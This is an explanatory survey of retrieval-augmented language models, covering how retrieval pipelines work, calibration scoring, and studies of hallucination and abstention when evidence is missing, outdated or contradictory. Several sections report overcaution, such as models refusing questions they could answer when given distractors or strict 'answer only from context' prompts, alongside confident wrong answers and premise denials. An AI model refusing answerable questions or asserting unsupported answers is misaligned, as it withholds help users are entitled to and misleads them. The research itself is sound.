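# Overconfidence and hallucination in retrieval-augmented language models when evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory

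## How a model answers from retrieved documents, and what can go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Without retrieval, it can use only what it learned in training, which does not cover events after a certain date or a company's private files. Retrieval can supply this missing information. Chatbots that search the web use RAG, as do many customer-service assistants and tools for searching legal or medical literature.

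Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model with 400 million parameters to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Human judges compared 452 pairs of outputs from a quiz-writing task, and found the combined system more factual than the same model without retrieval in 42.7 percent of pairs and less factual in 7.1 percent.

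### From document to answer

Suppose a visitor asks a ferry company's chatbot when the last Sunday boat leaves the island.

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts the company's documents into short passages, called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) used chunks of 128 tokens, with neighbouring chunks sharing 25 tokens so that a short sentence at the cut appears whole in one of them. Cutting alone can lose the answer. If the heading "Sundays" ends one chunk and the sailing times open the next, no chunk holds both. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tried four chunk sizes from 80 to 140 tokens and recorded, before running any search, whether the chunks of each size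 still contained the right answer. That pipeline also discarded chunks of about 20 tokens or fewer, and a one-line timetable entry could easily be that short.

The chunks then go into an index, which is usually either sparse or dense. A sparse index matches exact words, which suits route numbers and names. A dense index stores an embedding for each chunk, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a question about the "last boat" can retrieve a chunk that says "final sailing". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping both kinds of index.

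The system may first rewrite the question into several search queries, adding synonyms or a made-up answer whose wording might resemble the real one. It compares the queries with the index and takes the closest chunks, 200 of them in the textbook's sample code. A slower, more accurate model called a re-ranker then reorders them, and the sample code keeps the top eight. Both steps score relevance, but a relevant passage may not contain the answer. For example, a page on Sunday fares is close to the visitor's question in wording and subject but does not help answer it. Researchers call such a passage a distractor.

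Next the system assembles the context, which is the retrieved text given to the model with the question. It can drop duplicates, prefer recent pages and keep each passage's date and address. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which opens with "Based on the following context, answer the question", followed by five chunks and the question. GPT-5 writes the reply. The template has no instruction for when the chunks lack the answer. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) include a prompt with a note before the passages that the answer may not be among them. Van Duijn and colleagues want the model to abstain (decline to give a definite answer) or ask for clarification when the evidence falls short.

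The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the question, the retrieved passages and the words it has already produced, and the system picks one, often the most likely. A basic pipeline does not check the finished sentence against the passages. The model produces a sentence such as "The last boat leaves at 18:40" by the same process whether or not that time appears in its context.

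The last step is to add citations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets customers supply their own documents as search results, and the parts of the answer that draw on a document then cite its source and title. Citation faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the cited page when it produced the claim, is separate from whether the page supports the claim.

### When the model runs the search

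The pipeline above searches once for every question, even when no search is needed. In a newer arrangement, the model decides when to search. The documentation of Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a loop in which Claude decides from the prompt whether to search and writes a query, Anthropic's servers run it and return the results, and Claude may search again before writing a final answer with citations. Typically, a question about a single fact takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more. Deep research agents repeat the same loop over many steps and then write a report.

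This design adds points of failure. Claude searches for information that changes, such as prices and recent news, and answers questions about stable knowledge directly. If it mistakes a changeable fact for a stable one, the user gets a closed-book answer, written without retrieved text, even though the product advertises web search. Some systems search only when the model's own confidence falls below a threshold. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, this saves time and often improves answers, but a confidently wrong model would never trigger the search that could correct it. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool also let Claude write code that filters the results before they reach the context, which removes clutter but might also remove the answer. A search that finds nothing returns an empty list, which the system does not treat as an error, so the user finds out only if the model includes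 that in its answer.

In Anthropic's sample response, the quoted source text supports only part of the answer. Asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model gives a date and a town, Petoskey in Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The quoted snippet, which can be up to 150 characters long, includes the date but ends before any mention of the town. The full page may well name the town, but a reader has to open the page to check.

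### Two sources in one answer

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without any document. It is named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A RAG system draws on both parametric knowledge and the context when it answers. Lewis and colleagues found the two mixed within a single sentence. One version of their system could reweight the retrieved documents for every token. As it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the weight on the document naming *A Farewell to Arms* was high when the title began, then levelled off after the title's first token because the model no longer needed the document. When the model that writes the answers was run without retrieval and given only the words "The Sun", it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* from parametric knowledge.

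When retrieval fails, a model can sometimes answer correctly from parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. The system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8 percent of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the right answer. A system that can only copy from documents would score zero on these questions. But the ability to answer without a supporting document also lets a model write a fluent answer when it lacks the knowledge too, and the reader cannot see which parts of an answer come from the documents and which from the model.

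Three defects of the evidence put this mixture under strain, and the ferry serves for all of them.

- Missing: the search returns weekday sailings and Sunday fares, but no Sunday timetable. The passages lack what researchers call sufficient context, enough information for a definite answer, true or not.
- Outdated: the search returns last summer's timetable, which was right when the company published it.
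- Contradictory: the company's page gives 18:40 and the tourist office gives 19:15. Or the only page found gives 18:40, and the model learned 19:15 in training.

An outdated source can sharply reduce a system's accuracy. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues asked their system to name the holders of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 68 percent of the 2018 leaders correctly with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but only 4 percent with the 2016 copy. The researchers presented this as a strength, since replacing the index updates the answers without retraining, but the benefit depends on someone replacing the index.

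*EvidentialRAG* (2026) points out that different kinds of source can also contradict each other, such as a text and a database of linked facts. Even when the evidence is sound, the model may ignore it, distort it or infer more than it supports.

### Support and truth

A claim in an answer has support if the retrieved text backs it. It is true if the world is as it says. These are independent properties, and most confusion in the subject comes from merging them. Suppose the retrieved page reads "On Sundays the last boat leaves at 18:40":

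| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "The last Sunday boat leaves at 18:40", and it does. | "The last Sunday boat leaves at 18:40", but the page has a misprint and the boat leaves at 18:10. |
| Unsupported | "The crossing takes 25 minutes." The page gives no duration, but the figure is right. | "Bicycles travel free." The page does not mention bicycles, and the company charges for them. |

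Hallucination is used to mean the whole bottom row, the whole right-hand column, or both. Older research on text summarisation compared a summary only with its source, and counted as hallucination anything that contradicted the source or that the source could not confirm. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits the term in two. A factuality hallucination is a statement that is false, such as one crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, or that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic. In the survey's example, the retrieved passage places the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in mountain ranges.

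Fadeeva and colleagues had small open models write long answers from three Wikipedia passages, then checked whether each claim was true and whether the passages supported it. For Llama 3B, 91.0 percent of the claims were true but only 37.3 percent were supported, so more than half must have been true but unsupported. This proportion is weak evidence about ordinary systems, because the prompt told the model to take half its claims from its own knowledge, but it shows how much the two scores can differ for the same answers. Fadeeva and colleagues consider truth the more important target for fact-checking. Someone who asks what is in a contract or a patient's file has reason to want support, because a true claim from another source doesn't answer the question.

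Treating unsupported answers as false ones can badly distort a measured hallucination rate. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers from three small models and had people label each as factually correct or not. They then had AI judges label the answers, as most large studies do, under different instructions. When told to check whether a short reference answer supported the response, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers as hallucinations. When told to look for contradictions and false details, it wrongly marked 40. Claude Opus 4.7's count changed little, from 28 to 24, so the error also depends on how a given judge interprets a loosely worded criterion. Many of the wrongly marked answers had simply added true information. The reference answers were only a few words long, and Valjakka and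 colleagues accept that support is often the right thing to measure in RAG. Still, a published hallucination rate means little unless readers know whether the judges counted unsupported answers or false ones.

### Three meanings of confidence

"The model was confident" can mean that it gave its own words a high probability, that it reported a high confidence score when asked, or that its answer sounded sure. These three signs of confidence often don't match.

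In the first meaning, confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. The product of these probabilities is the probability of that exact wording. Because every extra token lowers the product, researchers often take a geometric mean, the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. This score measures how expected the words are, which is related to whether they are correct but not the same. It also depends on all the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, even though the answers, and so the share that were correct, were the same. In a RAG system, the text before the answer includes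 the retrieved passages, so the score depends on them too.

Stated confidence is the text a model generates when asked how sure it is, such as "Confidence: 80%". According to *ConfTuner* (2025), the model has a probability for every number from 0 to 100 at the point where the number goes and writes one of them, and ordinary training does little to tie that choice to how often the model is right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities consistently separate right from wrong answers better than stated numbers do, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same result. Kim and Kang's results cast some doubt on that ranking, because the order depended on the prompt. Stated confidence did better than token probabilities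 read after a bare question, but worse than those read after the prompt that had produced the answer.

Of the three, tone is the only one most users see and the hardest to turn into a number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) collects studies of human speakers which show that *possible* can stand for any probability from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence of every kind, including hedges, may reflect a learned style of communication more than anything about the answer. Steyvers and Peters suspect that training works against hedging, because developers tune models towards answers that people prefer, and people tend to give lower ratings to answers that express doubt. Readers then rely more on the answers that sound sure.

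### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all the answers it gives at 80 percent, 80 percent are right. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. In each bin take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

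ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For example, a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 0.9 confidence and 40 with 0.6. Of the 60, 42 are right, an accuracy of 0.7 and a gap of 0.2. Of the 40, 22 are right, an accuracy of 0.55 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. ECE ignores the direction of a gap, so one has to check the bins to see that this model is overconfident in both.

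A low ECE can hide a useless score. The model in the example gets 64 of 100 answers right. Had it attached 0.64 to every one of them, its ECE would be zero, and a user would have no idea which 36 to distrust. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalises this too. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

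Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower score is better. The example scores 0.25, the same as a model that says 0.5 every time. Always saying 0.64 would score 0.23, so the model's confidence did worse than a constant that gives no information about which answers are right. A third measure, AUROC, considers only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. The example reaches about 0.58. A model can rank its answers fairly well and still be overconfident. Steyvers and Peters show this for GPT-3.5, an older model, which had an AUROC of 0.78 on multiple-choice questions.

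Computing any of these scores requires deciding whether a claim counts as right when the text supports it or when it is true. Fadeeva and colleagues used AlignScore, a small model that rates from 0 to 1 how well a text supports a claim. Its ratings had an ECE of 0.05 when checked against labels for support, and 0.40 when checked against labels for truth on Llama 3B's answers.

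## When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

### Relevance and sufficiency

A relevant page, such as the one on Sunday fares, can still lack the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed sorting retrieved text by whether it is sufficient. By their definition, a question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace must be answered with a place.

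*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's own account of the work, gives the example of a question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because the user mistyped the address or someone moved the page. This passage is highly relevant but does not answer the question. Another passage is sufficient because it places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The story is probably a legend, but the passage would count as sufficient either way.

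Joren and colleagues left truth out of the definition on purpose, because a working system has no answer key when it replies.

"Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient context for a question about Bob's birthplace, but it becomes sufficient if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille does. Context with contradictory passages is also labelled insufficient.

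To apply the definition to thousands of questions, Joren and colleagues used a language model as an automatic rater. People first labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts, many of them deliberately hard because the text mentioned the people or things in the question but did not answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched the human labels in 93 percent of cases when given instructions and one worked example, and in 87 percent with instructions alone. Checking whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the text matched them in 81 percent, but this method requires knowing the right answer in advance. With 115 cases, the 93 percent figure has a margin of error of roughly five points either way.

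### What the models of 2024 did

Joren and colleagues then gave several models questions from three public collections, with retrieved text of up to 6,000 tokens. One collection, Musique, has questions that require combining facts from several passages, and the rater judged the text insufficient for 55.4 percent of them. A second language model marked each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which here means a wrong answer.

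Retrieval improved overall accuracy and made the models abstain less. Across all questions, the abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100 to 18.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o. The drop alone is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the figures include questions whose passages contained the answer, and a model should abstain less on those.

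The wrong answers are better evidence. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient context, meaning text that did not contain the answer. Some of that rise may come from the questions themselves, because a question for which retrieval fails is probably harder than average. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of context raises a model's confidence.

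Even when the passages contained the answer, most of the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Sometimes the model failed to combine the facts, and sometimes the retrieved page conflicted with the answer key.

### Right answers from insufficient text

Abstaining whenever a rater judges the context insufficient would discard many correct answers. The leading models in the study correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions.

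Joren and colleagues sorted such cases by cause. Some correct answers were lucky guesses on questions where a guess has an even chance of being right, such as whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year or which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the model had to fill in what the text left out. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described the game and separately named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Another context listed the actresses in a film but not the television role the question asked about, so the model needed parametric knowledge. In a few cases, the rater or the judge had made a mistake.

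Joren and colleagues think that most of these correct answers came from what the models already knew. Prior knowledge cannot explain all of them, because many correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model answered correctly without documents. Insufficient text can still help by filling a gap in what the model knows or by showing which reading of an ambiguous question makes sense.

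Always abstaining when the context is insufficient would lose 35 to 62 right answers per 100 such questions in order to avoid the wrong ones. That might be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for trivia. Joren and colleagues instead used a method called selective generation, which combines the rater's label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer.

### Newer models and answers missing from both sources

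Joren and colleagues used only questions that had answers, any of which a model might have learned in training. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) includes questions whose answers should be in neither the documents nor the model's training data. It uses the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*, which gains new items with each update. The system could search the wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that copy and 300 were about features that the wiki documented later.

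One of the 300 questions is how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer is four, but the searchable pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and that answering would require information on whether copper horse armour exists. Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and so gives zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because an old wiki cannot show that an item does not exist now. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, made up a figure of eight.

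Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some both with and without a reasoning phase before the answer. On average, the models admitted that they lacked the answer on 17.1 percent of unanswerable questions without retrieval and on 56.4 percent with five retrieved passages. This is compatible with the fall in abstention that Joren and colleagues measured, because they counted abstentions on all questions, not only those where abstaining was right. The starting points also differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents, so retrieval could only lower its rate. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, abstained on 3.7 percent of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions without documents and on 71.3 percent with them. When a model would otherwise guess, a set of retrieved pages about horse armour can show that the item in question is not among them.

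Even so, more than four in ten responses to unanswerable questions were premise denials or unsupported answers. When the models could judge their own context and ask for up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell from 56.4 to 46.4 percent, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. GPT-5 mini had the largest drop in correct abstention among the commercial models, from 70.3 to 52.7 percent.

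Some simpler changes meant to improve retrieval had the same effect. In a comparison of 11 models, fetching ten passages instead of five lowered the average rate of correct abstention from 56.8 to 51.7 percent. In another comparison, of 12 models, rewriting the query and re-ranking the results lowered it from 54.7 to 49.8 percent. The rate fell for all 12, though the drop was small for most of them.

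A likely reason is that when the answer is missing, better searches find more plausible distractors. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, at first abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more retrieval it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Thakur and colleagues also tested removing the short story that opens each question. They wrote these stories from older wiki pages, and the stories tend to pull those pages into the results. Removing them raised correct abstention from 50.9 to 57.4 percent in ten models, but it also shortened the questions, so distractors may not explain the whole difference. The experiment with extra retrieval rounds added more text, new queries and a prompt asking the model to assess its context, so it cannot separate their effects.

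*DeclineCraft* covers a single, well-maintained wiki. The commercial models it tests are smaller, cheaper ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not carry over to the largest models of late 2026.

### Questions that no document can answer

A newer copy of the wiki would answer the question about copper horse armour, but some questions can't be answered by any search. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions had answers that nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). They matched the answerable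 questions to these in length and subject, so that a model could not tell the two halves apart by style.

Nine models answered every question twice, once from parametric knowledge and once with a tool that searched Wikipedia. A response counted as an abstention if it admitted uncertainty, asked for clarification or corrected the premise. The table gives averages over the nine models, in percent.

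| Type of question | Right answers to answerable questions, without and with search | Abstentions on unanswerable questions, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 |
| Missing information | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 |
| All | 55.5 → 68.8 | 54.7 → 47.7 |

Overall, Xie and colleagues report a relative gain of 24.0 percent in answer accuracy and a relative loss of 12.8 percent in abstention accuracy. In percentage points, the gain is 13.3 and the loss is 7.0.

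Much of the loss comes from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight models fell from an average of 52.7 to 50.2 percent, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. For most of the models, search brought a large gain on answerable questions and a small loss on unanswerable ones. The low level of abstention is a bigger problem than the decline. With or without search, the models gave a direct answer to about half of the unanswerable questions, and to more than seven in ten of those with missing information.

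Searching can lead a model to give a worse answer. Asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 replied without search that Atlantis has no accepted location because nobody has shown that it existed. After one search, it offered the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising site. Asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini pointed out without search that dragons are mythical. When it used search, it reversed the question and named two lizards that might eat the rat, the Australian water dragon and the Chinese water dragon.

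More searching did not help here either. Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from zero to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer fell from 52.3 to 46.3 percent.

#### Pages that state that nobody knows

Xie and colleagues then used a language model to classify each retrieved page by whether it gave a reason to abstain, for instance by stating that the matter is unresolved or that the question rests on a mistake. When all the pages for an unanswerable question gave such a reason, six models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time. When none did, they abstained 16 to 20 percent of the time, and when only some did, the rates fell in between.

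Such pages made up only 13 to 22 percent of the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions, depending on the model. People write about what they know, so few encyclopedia articles list what nobody has found out. In the ferry example, the company may publish a weekday timetable without stating that there is no Sunday service. A model that needs such a statement to abstain will seldom find one.

The comparison does not prove that the pages caused the abstentions. Famous mysteries often have pages discussing them, and a model may recognise questions about them as unanswerable even without those pages. Xie and colleagues tested this more directly by adding ten invented documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information was unavailable. Average abstention rose only from 50.2 to 53.8 percent. They suggest that the invented documents ranked too low to be retrieved, or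 that ordinary pages outnumbered them. If so, the test provides little evidence about what a model does when it reads such a document.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Distractors can also have the opposite effect on a model. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) first asked small open models each question repeatedly without documents to find out which questions they could answer on their own. They then gave the models ten passages, either all distractors or nine distractors and one passage with the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, in percent.

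| Context | Questions refused | Refused, among questions it could answer alone | Right, among questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0 | 41.1 |
| Ten distractors | 36.3 | 35.5 | 16.8 |
| Nine distractors and one good passage | 0 | 0 | 86.3 |

With ten distractors, the model refused more often and was also wrong more often when it answered. About half of its refusals were to questions it could have answered correctly with no documents. The distractors made it more cautious but no better at judging when to answer. Adding a single good passage removed both the unnecessary refusals and the added errors.

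Confidence followed a similar pattern, at least on one kind of measure. Zhou and colleagues had a model answer each question 16 times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. For a Llama model on English questions, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten distractors and 0.026 with nine distractors and one good passage. With 19 distractors and the good passage, it was 0.028. For Qwen on Chinese questions, distractors raised the score only slightly, from 0.250 to 0.261, and including the good passage lowered it to 0.078.

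Confidence that the model stated in words or numbers followed a different pattern. On the English questions, with one of the four prompts that Zhou and colleagues tried, its Brier score was worst with no documents, at 0.445, and improved to 0.139 with ten distractors. These scores also leave out refused questions, so each setting covers a somewhat different set. Part of the improvement from a good passage is automatic, because the model gives the same right answer nearly every time when the passage contains it, and high confidence in answers that are nearly all right produces a low Brier score. The result is encouraging for systems whose retrieval works, but it does not show that a model can detect when retrieval has failed.

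### What the instruction, the passages and the model contribute

Each of the three can change the abstention rate by tens of percentage points. The most extreme result for an instruction comes from *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), which tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known people and places. The prompt told the model to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it was right in 83.7 percent of runs and never abstained.

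That instruction hurt accuracy even with ordinary retrieval. The model scored 77.6 percent, lower than with no documents at all. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without documents but replied "Not enough information" with them, because the search had not found the answer.

The instruction to abstain also works against distractors, which are harder to dismiss than off-topic passages. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models five passages that the retriever had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. All the prompts told the models to use only the context, and the required answer format had a field for choosing "answer" or "abstain". Without an explicit rule to abstain, two models answered at most 4 percent of these questions, but the third, Phi-4-mini, answered 26.7 percent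 on one of the two question sets. When the prompt added a rule to abstain if the context was insufficient, none answered more than 1 percent.

The extra rule also made the models abstain more often when all the passages were good, reducing the share of those questions they answered from 91.7 to 79.3 percent. Just over half of the answers they no longer gave had been wrong.

When given only distractor passages, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on almost every question in Setiawan's test but on 36.3 percent in the test by Zhou and colleagues. The explicit instruction and the "abstain" field probably account for much of the gap, though the questions, their language and the passages also differed. A developer who wants abstention should give the model a clear way to abstain, then check how many good answers are lost as a result.

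A milder instruction may sacrifice fewer correct answers. Xie and colleagues told six models that a question might be unanswerable and that "I don't know" was an acceptable reply, without restricting them to the retrieved text. Average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. Thakur and colleagues borrowed a strict prompt from another benchmark. It allowed answers only from the context, and it made models decline many *Minecraft* questions that they could have answered.

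The passages matter most when the instruction leaves the model free to choose whether to answer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, ten distractors raised refusals from 2.7 to 36.3 percent, and one good passage reduced them to zero. The content of the passages matters more than their number. For a question without an answer, five pages that discuss why nobody knows help more than twenty that are only about the same subject.

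Models differ widely even with the same prompt and the same searchable pages. In the *DeclineCraft* test with one retrieval, Qwen3-Next 80B correctly abstained on 13 percent of unanswerable questions and Gemma 4 31B on 83 percent. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between this rate and model size or release date, although larger models answered more questions correctly. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a more accurate model is better at abstaining. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Without retrieval, it lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average in the 13 models where it could be switched on and off, often because a model moved from "I don't know" to "that does not exist" as it reasoned. With retrieval, it helped some models and harmed others.

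Models also differ in how often they refuse questions that the retrieved text answers. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused 12 percent of questions whose passages contained the answer. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to refuse too often, probably because they could not work out the answer from the passages.

A model can abstain at the right times without refusing many questions it could answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly 83 percent of the time and still attempted 95.7 percent of the answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off abstained correctly 87.7 percent of the time, but attempted only 78.7 percent of the questions it could have answered from the wiki.

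## When the retrieved text is out of date

A stale document was once correct but no longer applies, such as last summer's ferry timetable. It has the same route names, headings and days of the week as this summer's, and only the times differ, so a search for the last Sunday boat could easily return either.

### Why search returns old pages

Search ranks passages by how closely their words or meaning match the question, and a change of fact barely alters either. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared the embeddings of short statements on a scale where 1 means identical. Statements that contradicted an earlier one had an average similarity to it of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for statements that repeated it. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" is a smaller edit than rephrasing the sentence. No similarity cut-off reliably separated the two groups. However, the sample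 had only 22 contradictions and 32 repeats, and Yadav's company sells a memory product for this problem.

*TEMPS* (2026) attributes this to training, which does not teach the underlying language encoders to distinguish one period from another. A question about who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017 can match a passage about other years as well as it matches one about those years.

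In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June 2024 onwards and extracted sentences whose facts had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with a current and an outdated answer. The resulting benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine that holds old and new versions of the articles.

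When the engine ranked by words alone, the top five results included an outdated document for 88.4 percent of questions and a current one for 87.1 percent. Lowering a document's score with age cut the outdated share to 49.5 percent, but it also cut the current share to 70.2 percent. Better matching of meaning did not reduce outdated results. Adding a re-ranker to one embedding model raised the current share from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, but it also raised the outdated share from 55.1 to 56.8 percent.

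### An old passage beside the current one

A model can still answer correctly if it receives both versions and picks the right one. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions. The prompt included the current date, the date of each document's last change, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The table shows the results, in percent, when they added one outdated passage to a current passage and two distractors. The remaining responses expressed uncertainty.

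| Model | Right, without and with the outdated passage | Wrong, without and with the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 → 80.8 | 4.3 → 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 → 68.5 | 4.9 → 19.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 → 53.7 | 4.1 → 19.9 |

Distractors did far less damage. Raising their number from two to six lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The effect of passage order varied by model. Llama 70B answered 88.0 percent correctly with the newest passage first and 74.4 percent with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, at 61.7 percent against 40.8 percent. A developer who sorts passages by date would need to test which order suits the model.

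The models did worst when the search found only the outdated passage. In that case, they often gave confident wrong answers. They more often answered that they did not know when the context contained neither the outdated passage nor the current one.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on this particular test. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent reasoning models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Adding outdated pages to the current ones lowered accuracy by 6.3 points (nine questions) for both GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.8-27B, and by 7.5 points for GLM-4.7-Flash.

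Hu and colleagues also point out that nearly all the wrong documents in *HoH* are older than the right one, so a model can score well by choosing the newest. They made this shortcut fail by adding newer pages that answer a slightly different question. For example, a 2026 page names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Album of the Year awards, while the question concerns winners of every kind. With such pages added, GPT-5.4 mini lost 15.3 points and Qwen3.8-27B lost 8.3. In another test, they swapped the dates of current and outdated pages but left the text unchanged. Scores fell by 7.3 points, so recent models evidently use dates, and wrong dates can mislead them.

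### An old document on its own

In these tests, the context also included the current page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studied the harder case, where the model knows the right answer but receives only an outdated document.

Ahmed and colleagues give an example from law in their introduction. In 1984 the US Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision established that courts should defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2024 the court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A legal guide from 2020 that describes the old rule was right at the time. A model that learned about the 2024 decision in training would correctly answer on its own that courts no longer have to defer, but given the guide, it might answer that they do. The researchers call this stale-document poisoning, although nobody has to forge the document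 or mean any harm.

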